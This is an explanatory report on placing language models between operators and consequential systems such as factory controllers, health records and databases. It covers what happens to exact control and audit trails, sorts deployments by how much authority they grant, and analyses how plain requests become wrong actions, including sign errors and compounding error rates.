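# Operating consequential systems through language models: what happens to exact control and the audit trail

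## What does an operator give up by typing a request instead of using a fixed control?

An operator is the person responsible for a system who asks for an action, whether in a plant, a clinic or a server team. For most of the history of computing, operators have used fixed controls such as buttons, menus, forms and commands with a set spelling. Engineers can now put a large language model, called a language front end, between the operator and the system. The operator types or speaks an ordinary sentence, and the model turns it into the command that runs.

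In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) built a language front end for factory machines because industrial touch panels tend to bury their functions in deep menus, which take time to navigate and may require extra training. Typing a request lets the operator skip the menus, but what the operator gives up depends on how the menus and buttons helped.

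In a factory, an operator's command goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves. The *programmable logic controller* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists logic, timing, counting and arithmetic among a PLC's functions. The operator sends the command through an operator panel, or human-machine interface. NIST's *human-machine interface* entry covers panels ranging from a board of buttons and indicator lights to an industrial PC with a colour display.

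Other workplaces have equivalents. An electronic health record holds a patient's history, test results and prescriptions, and clinicians place orders in it through forms and pick-lists. A database query is a statement in a formal language, usually SQL, that fetches or changes stored data. One line can change a single row or every row in a table. A server console is a text window where an administrator types commands, which the machine runs immediately with the permissions of the administrator's account.

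### One request by three routes

Suppose an operator wants to reduce the temperature by 10 percent on a machine that is holding 80 °C.

An operator at a panel controls the heater indirectly, by entering a target value called the set point. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how a controller uses the set point and measurements from a sensor to send commands to an actuator, such as a valve or a switch. To lower the temperature by 10 percent, an operator who reads 80 on the display calculates the new value, 72, and enters it as the set point. The controller then cuts the heating, and the measured temperature gradually falls.

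A typed command does the same job with a simpler interface. EPICS, a software toolkit for running large scientific machines such as particle accelerators, has a command named `caput` that writes one value to one named variable. According to EPICS's *caput* manual page, the program reads the variable before and after writing and prints both results, labelled "Old" and "New". In *Channel Access and Client Tools*, a set of training slides for an accelerator facility, Johnson (2014) uses `caput` to set a variable to 1.2, and the first line of output gives the old value, 0. To set the temperature, the operator would type something like `caput temperature 72`, but would still have to calculate the 72 themselves.

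The language front end adds stages. Hofmann and colleagues connected theirs to a Siemens controller through OPC UA, a standard way for software to read and write a controller's variables. If the operator speaks the request, a speech recogniser transcribes it. The model receives the request along with a system prompt, a standing text that lists each variable's name, identifier and data type, and the credentials for logging in to the machine. It then produces a tool call, a structured command with a function name and arguments, which ordinary software runs. One function reads a value, another overwrites it, and a third adjusts it by an amount or a percentage. The temperature request needs the third function, with the variable "temperature", its identifier, its type (a 16-bit whole number), the amount −10 and the unit "percent".

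A Python function then logs in to the controller, does the arithmetic and writes 72, which the controller treats like any other number. After this change, the function returns its result to the model, which writes an answer for the operator. Hofmann and colleagues later moved the design to a spray-coating machine, where a request to start the process 20 percent faster ended with the spoken reply "I increased the speed by 20% and started the process".

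The operator chose the number 72 and entered it on the first two routes, but on the third the operator chose only the wording of the request, not the number.

### Exact control and auditable control

Control is exact when the same input in the same system state always produces the same action, and the operator can know which action that will be. System state means the current values that determine what a command will do, such as a guard's position, a lab result, or which database a session is connected to. In symbols, *a* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *a* is the action, *c* is the input, *s* is the state, and *f* is a fixed function. The operator knows *f* and enough of *s* to work out *a*.

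A machine whose controls have fixed functions can still surprise people. If the same button starts a stopped pump and stops a running one, an operator who is mistaken about whether the pump is running will trigger the wrong action, even though the equipment is working correctly. Human factors researchers call this a mode error.

A language model makes it hard to determine how a request maps to an action. Many deployments pick each piece of output partly at random, so identical requests can yield different tool calls. Engineers can turn off most of that randomness, but the model's input still includes more than the request. Hofmann and colleagues' test system appends each tool result to the message history, which the model processes along with the next request. "Reduce it by 10 percent" typed at 9:00 and again at 9:20 therefore gives the model two different inputs, and no operator can calculate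 how a model with billions of parameters will respond to either.

Hofmann and colleagues kept arithmetic out of the model partly so that the operation would stay deterministic. It is deterministic from the tool call onward, where an adjustment of −10 percent always changes a value of 80 in the same way. Before the tool call, the model has to translate the operator's words into a proposed action, and the operator can predict that translation only from past experience, not from a rule. Experience is enough for many purposes, and people rely on it when they delegate to colleagues, but it is a weaker basis for prediction than knowing what a button does.

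Control is auditable when a record links a person, a purpose and an action. NIST advises plants to track and monitor audit trails on the critical areas of their systems. Such a trail has to include an intent record, which shows what the operator asked for and approved, and an execution record, which shows which command ran, under whose credentials, and what it changed. At a panel, one log entry nearly serves as both. If a named operator entered 72, the entry records both what the operator asked for and what the controller received. But it omits the reason for the change, which investigators have always had to get from shift notes or the operator.

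### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) supplied the standard terms for the gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the distance from a person's goal to the commands needed to achieve it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the state of the system to the person's judgement of whether the goal has been met. In the paper's example, an operator wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and compare readings mentally. Displaying the rate of change would narrow the gulf of evaluation without changing the tank.

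A language front end greatly narrows the gulf of execution because the operator no longer needs to know the variable's identifier or the menu path, or to do the arithmetic. Hutchins and colleagues described an older version of this trade-off in high-level programming languages, where the machine translates the terms of the task into low-level instructions. But a compiler, unlike a language model, translates by rules that a programmer can look up.

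The gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of telling what state the system is in, may widen. Hutchins and colleagues contrast interfaces built as a conversation, in which the system describes a world the user cannot see, with interfaces built as a model world, in which the objects appear on the display and change as the user acts on them. A panel that shows the temperature falling to 72 gives the operator a measurement, whereas "I reduced the temperature by 10 percent" is a sentence that a model composed from a function's return value. When the operator hears it, the set point has moved but the machine is still hot. The model can use its reading function to confirm that the change took effect, but only if somebody asks or a designer has made the check automatic. The loss is greatest where the conversation replaces the display, and a plant can avoid much of it by keeping the old display running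 beside the new microphone.

The form of an interface may also affect how people regard the system. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early graphical office computer, Johnson and Roberts argued that graphical systems encourage people to think of them as tools. They considered natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect" and argued that these encourage people to think of assistants or coworkers instead. If so, some operators will believe what the assistant tells them without checking it.

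### Dijkstra's objection and the reply to it

The best-known argument against instructing machines in plain language is decades older than language models. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1979) accepted that a machine taking orders in English would do more of the work, but denied that people would therefore do less. He argued that communicating across an interface also takes work, so changing the interface can add work on both sides, which is why engineers prefer "narrow interfaces".

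Dijkstra's main argument is that formal languages make nonsense easier to exclude. Operations on a formal text are legitimate if they satisfy a few simple rules, and those rules exclude much of the nonsense that people can hardly avoid when writing in their native language. He saw this benefit in the history of programming. Machine code had almost no redundancy, which made it needlessly risky; with high-level languages, many silly mistakes produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. Programming in plain language would lose that gain, he argued, because its naturalness amounts to ease in making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He drew the same lesson from mathematics, which he said stalled in Greece because it remained verbal and pictorial, and advanced again with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole.

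Dijkstra also suspected that machines of this kind would be as difficult to make as to use. He was eventually proved wrong about making them, since Hofmann and colleagues assembled theirs from existing models, three functions and a list of variables, with no extra training. His concern about using them is harder to dismiss. The tool call is still a formal text, and software can reject one with a misspelt variable or with letters where a number belongs. But +10 is as well formed as −10, so syntax checks can't catch a model dropping the minus sign, as some did in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. The protection that Dijkstra valued now applies to the model's output but not to the operator's sentence.

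He was writing about programs, though, and an operator's request is usually one step chosen from a small set. Hofmann and colleagues' test controller, for example, had four variables. "Reduce the temperature by 10 percent" leaves less room for hidden nonsense than a page of instructions does. But a programmer can test a program before release, while an operator's command acts on the running machine.

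Defenders of plain language can reply that fixed controls hide meaning too. Hutchins and colleagues treat setting a switch or turning a steering wheel as expressions in an interface language. The link between form and meaning in programming languages is largely arbitrary, as it is in spoken ones, and people have to learn it. The `caput` command is an example. Where a variable takes one of a list of named options, the program by default tries the typed value first as a name and then as a position in the list. To write several values at once, the operator must enter the number of values, but the program ignores that number and counts them itself. `caput temperature 72` contains no unit, and an operator who types 720 by mistake has still written a grammatical command.

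An operator typing a request also has to remember the right word. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use, and found that two people favoured the same term less than one time in five. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives more of their results. To get rid of a file, people might try remove, delete, erase, kill or trash. Even with 20 synonyms for a command, two people had only about an 80 percent chance of choosing the same term for it. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 percent of the time.

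A language front end mostly solves the problem of synonyms, since "kill" and "trash" can both lead to the same function, but it still has to handle words with several meanings. Those figures also describe the words people choose spontaneously, whereas plant operators are trained. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who just thinks "delete that word" while their fingers type `dw`. The reply to Dijkstra is therefore strong for the occasional user but weak for someone who has run the same panel for ten years.

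People in conversation tend to settle on shared terms. In Brennan's experiments with simulated database interfaces, the computer sometimes asked whether the user's word meant the same as its own, and people then adopted the computer's word 94 percent of the time when typing and 88 percent when speaking. When the computer used its own word without comment, people adopted it 37 percent of the time when typing and 58 percent when speaking. Operators would probably use the plant's official variable names more often if the front end always answered with them.

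Language also handles some tasks that buttons handle badly. Hutchins and colleagues, who studied the appeal of direct manipulation, acknowledged that it suits repetitive operations poorly and has trouble distinguishing one item from a class of items. If line 3 has thirty valves, an operator can type "Close every valve on line 3" instead of pressing thirty buttons and risking a mistake with each press.

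### Meaning, state and record

An operator who types a request instead of using a fixed control risks losing three things, and can lose any one of them while keeping the others.

An operator who types a request gives up some control over what the command means. "Reduce the temperature by 10 percent" is ambiguous because a percentage of a temperature depends on the scale. Starting from 80 °C, a controller that stores Celsius would go to 72 °C, while one that stores Fahrenheit would go from 176 °F to 158.4 °F, or about 70.2 °C. An operator entering a set point sees the number and can reject it, whereas one typing a request may never learn that the model chose a scale.

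The operator also gives up knowledge of the system's state. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable while a protective light beam is clear and forbidden while something interrupts it. This kind of rule is called an interlock. Because the words of the request are the same in both cases, a step separate from translation, the admission check, has to decide whether the action may run now. The operator can also lose track of the state, especially with relative requests. If the set point starts at 80 °C, asking for 10 percent less twice and then 10 percent more twice leaves it at about 78.4 °C.

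The third thing an operator gives up is a clear record of who requested what. In Hofmann and colleagues' design, the login details for the machine are in the model's prompt, so unless the builders add something, a log at the controller would show the front end's account and not the person who spoke. The request would be in a different file, if anyone kept it. Suppose the temperature rose when it should have fallen. The execution record would show an adjustment of +10 percent, and investigators would have to establish whether the operator misspoke, the speech recogniser made an error or the model dropped a minus sign. They could do so only if they had the audio, transcript, prompt and tool call and could match them to one another. However, a saved request can also include the operator's purpose, which a set-point log lacks, as in "reduce the temperature by 10 percent, the coating is blistering."

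## Where do language models already stand between operators and the systems they run?

An operator who asks a language model to look up a temperature gives up far less control than one who asks it to change the temperature. Deployments differ most in how much authority their builders give the model, and nearly all fit one of four levels. At the read level, the model can fetch data and report it. At the advise level, it can also recommend an action, which a person then carries out with the ordinary controls. At the draft level, the model produces the command, program or note, but nothing takes effect until a person approves it. At the write level, the model can change the system directly, and a person approves only some of its actions or none.

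The software around the model sets the model's level of control. If the model can only call functions that fetch data, it cannot change a set point, even if the operator words a request badly or the model misreads it. This limit is an enforced rule, meaning that software applies it whatever the model decides. A system prompt telling the model to leave set points alone is only a written instruction, which the model may not follow.

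### Looking things up in the control room

The most cautious projects keep the model away from the equipment. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ten engineers maintain more than 250 supervisory applications, which staff use to oversee systems such as cooling, ventilation and radiation monitoring. The engineers also handle over 100 support tickets a month. *Use of LLM based chatbots for industrial control support* (Troiani Vargas, 2025) describes an internship project to put their knowledge into AccGPT, CERN's in-house language model service. The project's software collects and summarises old tickets from an archive of more than 30,000, and stores the useful summaries where the chatbot can search them. Troiani Vargas reports no accuracy figures and lists further experiments as a next step, so the project was still under evaluation in August 2025.

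*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) proposes a similar use at the American accelerator laboratory. Staff would search shift logs, engineering notes and procedures in plain language, though the paper records would first have to be scanned.

According to *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*, the company's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, uses a model called Copilot for Operations across its soldering machines. The copilot translates a machine's error codes into plain language and suggests fixes drawn from manuals, spare-part lists and the machine's history. Operators and maintenance engineers decide what to do.

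### Drafting the plant's program

ABB, a large automation supplier, uses a model earlier in a plant's life, when engineers write its control program. They work from a control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages that describes how the plant should behave. It might require that acid flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20 and 90 percent full. Engineers turn the narrative into function block diagrams, in which boxes represent sensors, valves and controllers, and lines represent the signals between them.

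*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) automates most of that translation. It splits the narrative into sections, and for each one a model picks the block types and a control strategy, such as holding two flows in a fixed ratio. The model then creates the blocks and connections, fills in the alarm limits and adds the interlocks, all in a compact text notation that ordinary code converts into a diagram. An engineer checks, corrects and tests the diagram in the usual programming software before deploying it to the controller.

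This arrangement preserves exact control better than a chat window on a running machine would, because the model translates only once, before deployment. After that, the controller follows fixed logic that engineers can read. A translation error can reach the plant only if the engineer misses it.

Koziolek and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten narratives. They generated the narratives with a language model, from textbook descriptions and plant diagrams, because customers' narratives are confidential. The system chose the right control strategy every time and made 98.6 percent of the strategy's connections correctly. It set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly, and in the other five it either made up a value or missed one the narrative specified. The scores leave out glue logic (the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic that connect the blocks) because there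 are many valid ways to write it. Koziolek and colleagues say this logic is also especially hard to check.

They estimated that an engineer needs 86 to 128 minutes to build one section's diagram by hand, but only about 5 minutes to fix syntax errors in a generated one, which gives their headline saving of 94 to 96 percent of human labour. They excluded the time for checking that the diagram does what the narrative requires, a median of 43 minutes, because engineers have to do this either way. Adding it to both sides reduces the saving to between 63 and 72 percent, which is still large. All of these times are estimates, not timings of engineers at work.

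In 2025 ABB was integrating Spec2Control into its commercial engineering tools and had tried it on several customer projects, including a desalination plant. Siemens was at a similar stage with Engineering Copilot TIA, an assistant for TIA Portal, its software for programming controllers. Siemens says the assistant generates and modifies parts of a project from plain instructions. It was a beta version in December 2025, according to Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* (2025). Siemens began selling a related product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, by annual subscription in April 2026, according to Gangdolf's *Siemens automation in mid-2026* (2026), from a small firm's blog. These tools write directly to an engineering project, and the machine changes only when someone loads that project onto its controller.

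### Tuning a controller by request

In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues from Brigham Young University and the drug company Takeda brought the language model closer to a running process. They worked with model predictive control, in which a controller predicts how a process will behave and chooses the inputs with the lowest total penalty. This method can handle complicated processes, but tuning it takes expertise that many plant operators lack.

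In their system, the operator types a request such as "avoid overshoot". A model small enough to run on a local graphics card receives the request, a list of the controller's adjustable parameters and a running log of temperatures and heater settings. It outputs proposed changes as structured commands. A Python function extracts these, prompts the operator for "y" or "n", and sends the approved ones to the controller. This puts the system at the draft level.

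Pershing and colleagues tried four kinds of request on a small teaching kit with two heaters and two temperature sensors. When the operator wanted the first temperature to reach its target faster and the second slower, the model cut the first time constant from 30 seconds to 5 and raised the second to 60. The first temperature rose quickly and overshot by about 3 °C, as a control engineer would expect. When asked to prevent overshoot, the model raised both time constants to 60 seconds. This worked, but the model also issued several commands that changed nothing.

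The fourth request was to keep the first temperature between 38 and 42 degrees and its heater between 20 and 70 percent. The model produced four commands, and the controller applied all of them. The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly went above 42. The reason lies in the quantity the controller minimises, which is roughly

*Φ* = Σ(*w*ₕ*e*ₕ + *w*ₗ*e*ₗ) + *P*.

Here *e*ₕ and *e*ₗ are how far the predicted temperature lies above or below the permitted band at each future step, *w*ₕ and *w*ₗ are the weights on those amounts, and *P* is the penalty for using the heaters and changing their output. The operator used the word "keep" for both the temperature and the heaters, but only the heater limits became absolute. Going above 42 degrees adds to the total but is not forbidden.

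The operator had approved the commands, but noticing the difference required knowing how the controller treats each parameter. Pershing and colleagues built the system for people without that knowledge. They showed that such requests can work, but they reported no error rate and ran their tests on a two-heater kit, which is very different from a drug factory.

### Acting on live equipment

Some systems already go further. Hofmann and colleagues' spray-coating machine, which changed speed on a spoken request, operates at the write level. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes prototypes in which models plan and control production through digital twins, software representations that stay synchronised with the physical equipment. Xia concludes that safety-critical conditions still require human intervention.

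*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) reports the first deployment of a system of language model agents in a production synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense light for experiments. The system, called the Accelerator Assistant, works on top of the EPICS control software at the Advanced Light Source in California. From one request, it can find the right variables, retrieve archived data, and write and run scripts. A function that runs whatever script the model writes potentially lets the model do anything the account running the script is allowed to do, so the account's permissions and any review of the script matter more than the wording of the request.

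*Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for beamlines, the stations where scientists use a synchrotron's light. Its agent can run a scan from a single sentence, but the software shows the scientist a yes/no question in the chat before a high-stakes action. The logbook records every tool call with its parameters and the authenticated user who triggered it. Separate systems, in which the agent has no part, protect people and equipment by blocking unsafe commands, whether they come from a model, a person or another program.

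### Factory databases and servers

Inductive Automation's Ignition software connects plant equipment to databases and operator screens. In the company's forum thread *MCP Module Early Access*, a contractor passed on one factory's complaint that many of its engineers did not know which screen held the data they needed, let alone how to write a database query. The factory wanted a text box where employees could type a question and have an AI agent query the database.

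Inductive Automation (2025) announced a module that would help builders connect language models to plant systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to other software. An early preview was available by February 2026, without technical support or ready-made tools. A plant's engineers have to write a script for each action the model may take, so they decide how much authority it gets. The company's sample configuration exposes every tool in a project, but engineers can list specific tools instead.

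About 80 percent of early users wanted agents to help with development work, such as writing scripts and building screens. One user who shared homemade tools on the forum said they "need way more testing before I turn this loose on anything I care about".

An independent package, *ignition-mcp*, supplies the missing tools. Socket's page for the package lists 43, which let an assistant change plant variables, administer the Ignition server and deploy operator screens. The package is read-only by default, and writing requires an explicit opt-in. The opt-in appears to be a setting. If so, whoever installs the package approves a class of actions in advance, and the operator may never be asked to approve an individual action.

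### Inside the health record

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant that clinicians at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, can open inside Epic, the hospital's electronic health record. The hospital runs the model on its own server. For each question, software retrieves the patient's medications, allergies and conditions, along with up to 20 clinical documents, and adds them to the prompt. The answer links to its sources. Epic issues an access token that enforces the clinician's existing permissions, so the assistant can see only what the clinician is allowed to see.

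In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. Summaries and searches for specific facts each made up about 29 percent of conversations, suggestions for a diagnosis 25 percent, and drafting notes 15 percent. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, of which only 11 percent were for help with clinical decisions.

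The assistant reads, advises and drafts. Griot and colleagues describe no function for changing the record or placing an order. Other researchers have tested such tasks on benchmarks. A wrong answer can still do harm if a clinician acts on it. One physician complained that the assistant confused preventive with therapeutic doses of anticoagulants, and another that it had missed a patient's cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug.

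Nobody knows how common such errors are. Physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers in the pilot, 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably, and in the wider rollout users rated fewer than 1 percent. The study shows that clinicians will use such an assistant but not that it improves care, because it did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

Other clinical products mostly draft text. Griot and colleagues cite a rollout at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, where software that listens to consultations and writes notes saved more than 7,000 physicians an estimated 15,700 hours in total. Clinicians still have to review and edit such notes. A trial of drafted replies to patients' messages in Epic found no measurable reduction in workload.

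### The case for asking in plain language

Language models have considerable appeal in several of these settings. The Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 process variables, far too many to browse comfortably through menus. In Pershing and colleagues' work, operators can ask for a smoother heater without learning which parameter smooths it. Vendors also have staffing in mind. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a Siemens presentation, lists relief from the shortage of skilled automation engineers among the product's benefits.

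Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, tested whether people perform better with a commercial dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Twenty participants, 18 of them from computer science, used both to answer questions about a simulated factory. With each interface, they did one lookup task and one harder problem, such as finding the cutting machine that wasted the most money idling. The researchers measured time, accuracy and mental workload, then interviewed everyone.

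Ten people did each task with the chatbot and ten with the dashboard. The chatbot users took 41 percent less time on one lookup task and 46 percent less on one of the harder problems, with no clear difference on the other two tasks. They were clearly more accurate on only one task and reported a clearly lower workload on only one. Twelve participants rated the chatbot more useful, and two rated the dashboard more useful. But 18 said they would use the dashboard when they needed confidence, two said they would use both, and none chose only the chatbot.

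The interviews help explain that split. Participants liked getting an answer from the chatbot in "one shot", while the dashboard let them see the underlying numbers. Some asked the chatbot the same question again to check whether its answer would change, so it saved them less effort. The dashboard also had failings, and one participant zoomed in on a machine and could not get back.

Twenty people, mostly computer science students, are not a representative sample of plant managers. The lookup tasks always came first, so practice and fatigue could have affected results on the harder tasks. One of the researchers holds a senior post at the company that makes the dashboard.

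The same group addressed the first problem in a larger experiment, reported in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot or a dashboard, and three tasks of increasing difficulty. The chatbot group reported a lower overall workload and finished the easiest task in 81 seconds on average, against 118 for the dashboard group. On the harder tasks the chatbot group was slower, though by margins that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 76 percent with the chatbot and 73 percent with the dashboard, which is not a reliable difference. On the hardest task, both groups scored about 50 percent.

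These results support plain-language access for simple questions, especially from people who don't know the screens. They provide much less evidence about giving commands, because both chatbots could only read data. A manager can check a doubtful answer on the dashboard, but an operator who doubts a command that has already run must also deal with the change it made to the machine.

| Setting | Example | Authority granted | Who approves |
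|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | CERN support chatbot (project, 2025) | Read and advise | Staff decide whether to act on an answer |
| Industrial control | Siemens Copilot for Operations, Erlangen (in use) | Advise | Operator or maintenance engineer |
| Industrial control | ABB Spec2Control (entering commercial tools, 2025) | Draft control logic | Control engineer, before deployment |
| Industrial control | Siemens Engineering Copilot TIA (beta, 2025) | Write to the engineering project | Engineer, before loading the controller |
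| Industrial control | Brigham Young and Takeda tuning system (laboratory kit) | Draft controller settings | Operator, by answering "y" or "n" |
| Industrial control | *Lightfall* beamline agent (deployed) | Write | Scientist, for high-stakes actions only |
| Clinical software | Saint-Luc assistant in Epic (in routine use) | Read, advise and draft notes | Clinician |
| Clinical software | Note-writing software at Kaiser Permanente (in use) | Draft notes | Clinician, who reviews and edits |
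| Databases | Figliè and colleagues' factory chatbot (experiment) | Read | Nobody, since it cannot change the data |
| Servers | ignition-mcp (independent package) | Read by default, write after opt-in | Whoever enables writing |

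## How does a plain request become the wrong action?

To turn "reduce the speed by 10" into a tool call, a language model has to choose a function, a variable, a number, a sign and a unit, and then stop after one call. If it gets any of these wrong, the controller will usually still accept the command. Hofmann and colleagues measured how often this happened on their factory test controller and sorted the failures by type.

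### Fifty commands to a Siemens controller

The test controller, a Siemens S7-1500, had four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. The models could call the read, write and adjust functions. The researchers had GPT-5 Chat generate 50 commands, which they then reviewed. Fifteen commands changed one variable, fifteen changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. One of the hardest asked the model to halve the speed, lower the temperature by 100 and fill in both text fields. (Whether a machine should obey an order to lower its temperature by 100 is a separate question from whether the model translated it correctly.)

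The researchers gave the commands in sequence to five models. Three were proprietary OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), and two were open-weight models (gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b), which a plant can download and run on its own computers. The researchers logged all four variables after each command and counted it as correct only if every affected variable was right. GPT-5 mini got 49 of 50 commands right (98 percent), GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each, and the open-weight models got 45 each (90 percent).

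Fifty commands are too few to rank the top three models. A model that scores 49 out of 50 could have a true failure rate well below 1 percent or as high as about 10 percent.

One of the 15 failures across the 250 runs was a question. GPT-5 mini asked the operator to confirm its interpretation of command 48, and the scoring counted any question as an error. Three of the other four models carried out that command wrongly, so asking was a sensible response.

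The other 14 failures were wrong actions. The table gives one example of each type and its effect on a motor that starts at a speed of 50.

| Part of the command about speed | Correct speed | What the model did | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reduce speed by 10" | 40 | GPT-5 adjusted by 10 instead of −10 | 60 |
| "Increase speed by 20" | 70 | Qwen3:32b made the adjustment twice | 90 |
| "Drop motorspeed 5" | 45 | GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 | 5 |
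| "Adjust motorspeed to 30" | 30 | gpt-oss:20b increased the speed by 30 | 80 |

Sign errors, mostly a missing minus sign, accounted for nine of the 14. In English the verb gives the direction of a change, while the adjust function takes it from the sign of the number. If a model copies the 10 from "reduce by 10" into the function without adding a minus sign, the function increases the value by 10.

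Three failures involved repeated calls, including one that also had a sign error. Hofmann and colleagues think the models misinterpreted the first call's result in the message history. Repeating an adjustment changes the value again, whereas repeating a write, such as setting a text field to "Done", leaves it the same.

GPT-5 nano misinterpreted the verb in two commands. "Drop motorspeed 5" lacks the word "by", but few people would read it as "set the speed to 5". In the last failure, the model chose the wrong function. The phrase "to 30" called for a write, but the operator's word "adjust" was also the name of the function for relative changes, which may have misled the model.

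### How one mistake carries over to the next command

Suppose the motor is running at 50, the operator asks for 10 less, and the model drops the minus sign. The speed is now 60, but the operator believes it is 40. The operator then asks for 20 more, and the model carries this out correctly. The speed rises to 80, although the operator expects 60.

That gap of 20 stays the same after every later request to add or subtract a fixed amount. A percentage request scales the gap, so halving the speed gives 40 when the operator expects 30. The gap closes only when someone sets the speed to a stated value or notices the gap and corrects it.

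Hofmann and colleagues scored each command on its own, so they counted the right speed adjustment as correct even if an earlier mistake had left the speed itself wrong. This is a fair way to compare models, but it means that 98 percent is the share of commands translated correctly. The machine may have been in the state the operator expected less often than that.

On the spray-coating machine that later used the same design, a robot arm moves the applicator along a bundle of wire, and operators can change settings such as the coating length, application speed and spraying pressure. The model can also start a whole process by writing a phrase such as "Apply Coating" to an action variable. When asked to start 20 percent faster, it made one call to raise the speed and another to start the coating. A wrong sign in the first call would have lowered the speed instead and directly affected the product.

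The demonstration worked, but Hofmann and colleagues published no error count for the coating machine, and the scores from the test controller may not apply to it. The machine runs a smaller model that was not among the five they tested. Most requests to it are in German, and they pass through a speech recogniser, which the earlier tests left out.

Error rates also depend on what the operator asks for. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) reports tests in which a model edited industrial robot programs on request. The model was correct 99.63 percent of the time when changing an argument, such as a speed, 91.97 percent when adding an offset, and 83.72 percent when reversing a movement.

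### What a small error rate means over a shift

An accuracy of 98 percent sounds high for one command, but operators issue many. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p*ᵗ. The chance of an unbroken run falls to *s* after about

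*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For 100 commands at 98 percent, the chance that all succeed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

| Accuracy per command | Expected errors in 100 commands | Chance that all 100 succeed | Commands before an error becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 96% | 4 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 98% | 2 | 13% | 35 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 6,932 |

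A small gain in accuracy therefore matters a great deal. Raising accuracy from 98 to 99.9 percent makes an error during a shift unlikely rather than likely, though a test of 50 commands could hardly detect the improvement.

The independence assumption fails in several ways, and their effects don't all go in the same direction. One is that errors cluster on particular requests. The 15 failures on the Siemens controller fell on 10 of the 50 commands, and command 48 accounted for four of them. If some wordings are hard and the rest are easy, two operators can face the same average error rate on paper but get very different results. One who never uses a hard wording may go months without an error, while a colleague who favors one gets the same error every day.

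Repeated trials of in-car assistants show the clustering more clearly. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an assistant with requests from a simulated driver, some of them ambiguous or impossible to fulfil. The assistant has 58 tools and must obey 19 rules. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each task three times with GPT-5.5, which succeeded 75.6 percent of the time on average. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have passed all three attempts on about 43 percent of tasks and at least one on more than 98 percent. It actually passed all three on 59.9 percent and at least one on 87.7 percent, so it succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others. On about 28 percent of tasks its results were mixed, which makes a control hard to trust.

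Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, the models made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected, and GPT-5 with this reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A front end that keeps its message history for a whole shift could be vulnerable if it runs a small, fast model without such reasoning.

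Finally, the formula treats every error as final, but an operator who asks for a lower speed and sees it rise can correct the error. The 13 percent is best read as a warning about multiplication rather than a forecast for a particular plant.

### Queries that run and answer a different question

An operator may notice that a motor has sped up. A wrong answer from a database is harder to spot, because people usually query one when they don't already know the answer.

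Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative case based on the kind they meet in practice. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a given chemical. The model writes a query that counts the rows whose location column names the state, and the database returns 2. The true answer is 213. The query undercounts because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state only in the prefix of each site's identifier. The column exists, the SQL is valid and the database counts the matching rows correctly, so no error message appears.

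A better model might find the prefix by inspecting the data, but it might have no reason to look. The people who maintain the records know about the change, but a new human analyst would probably make the same mistake.

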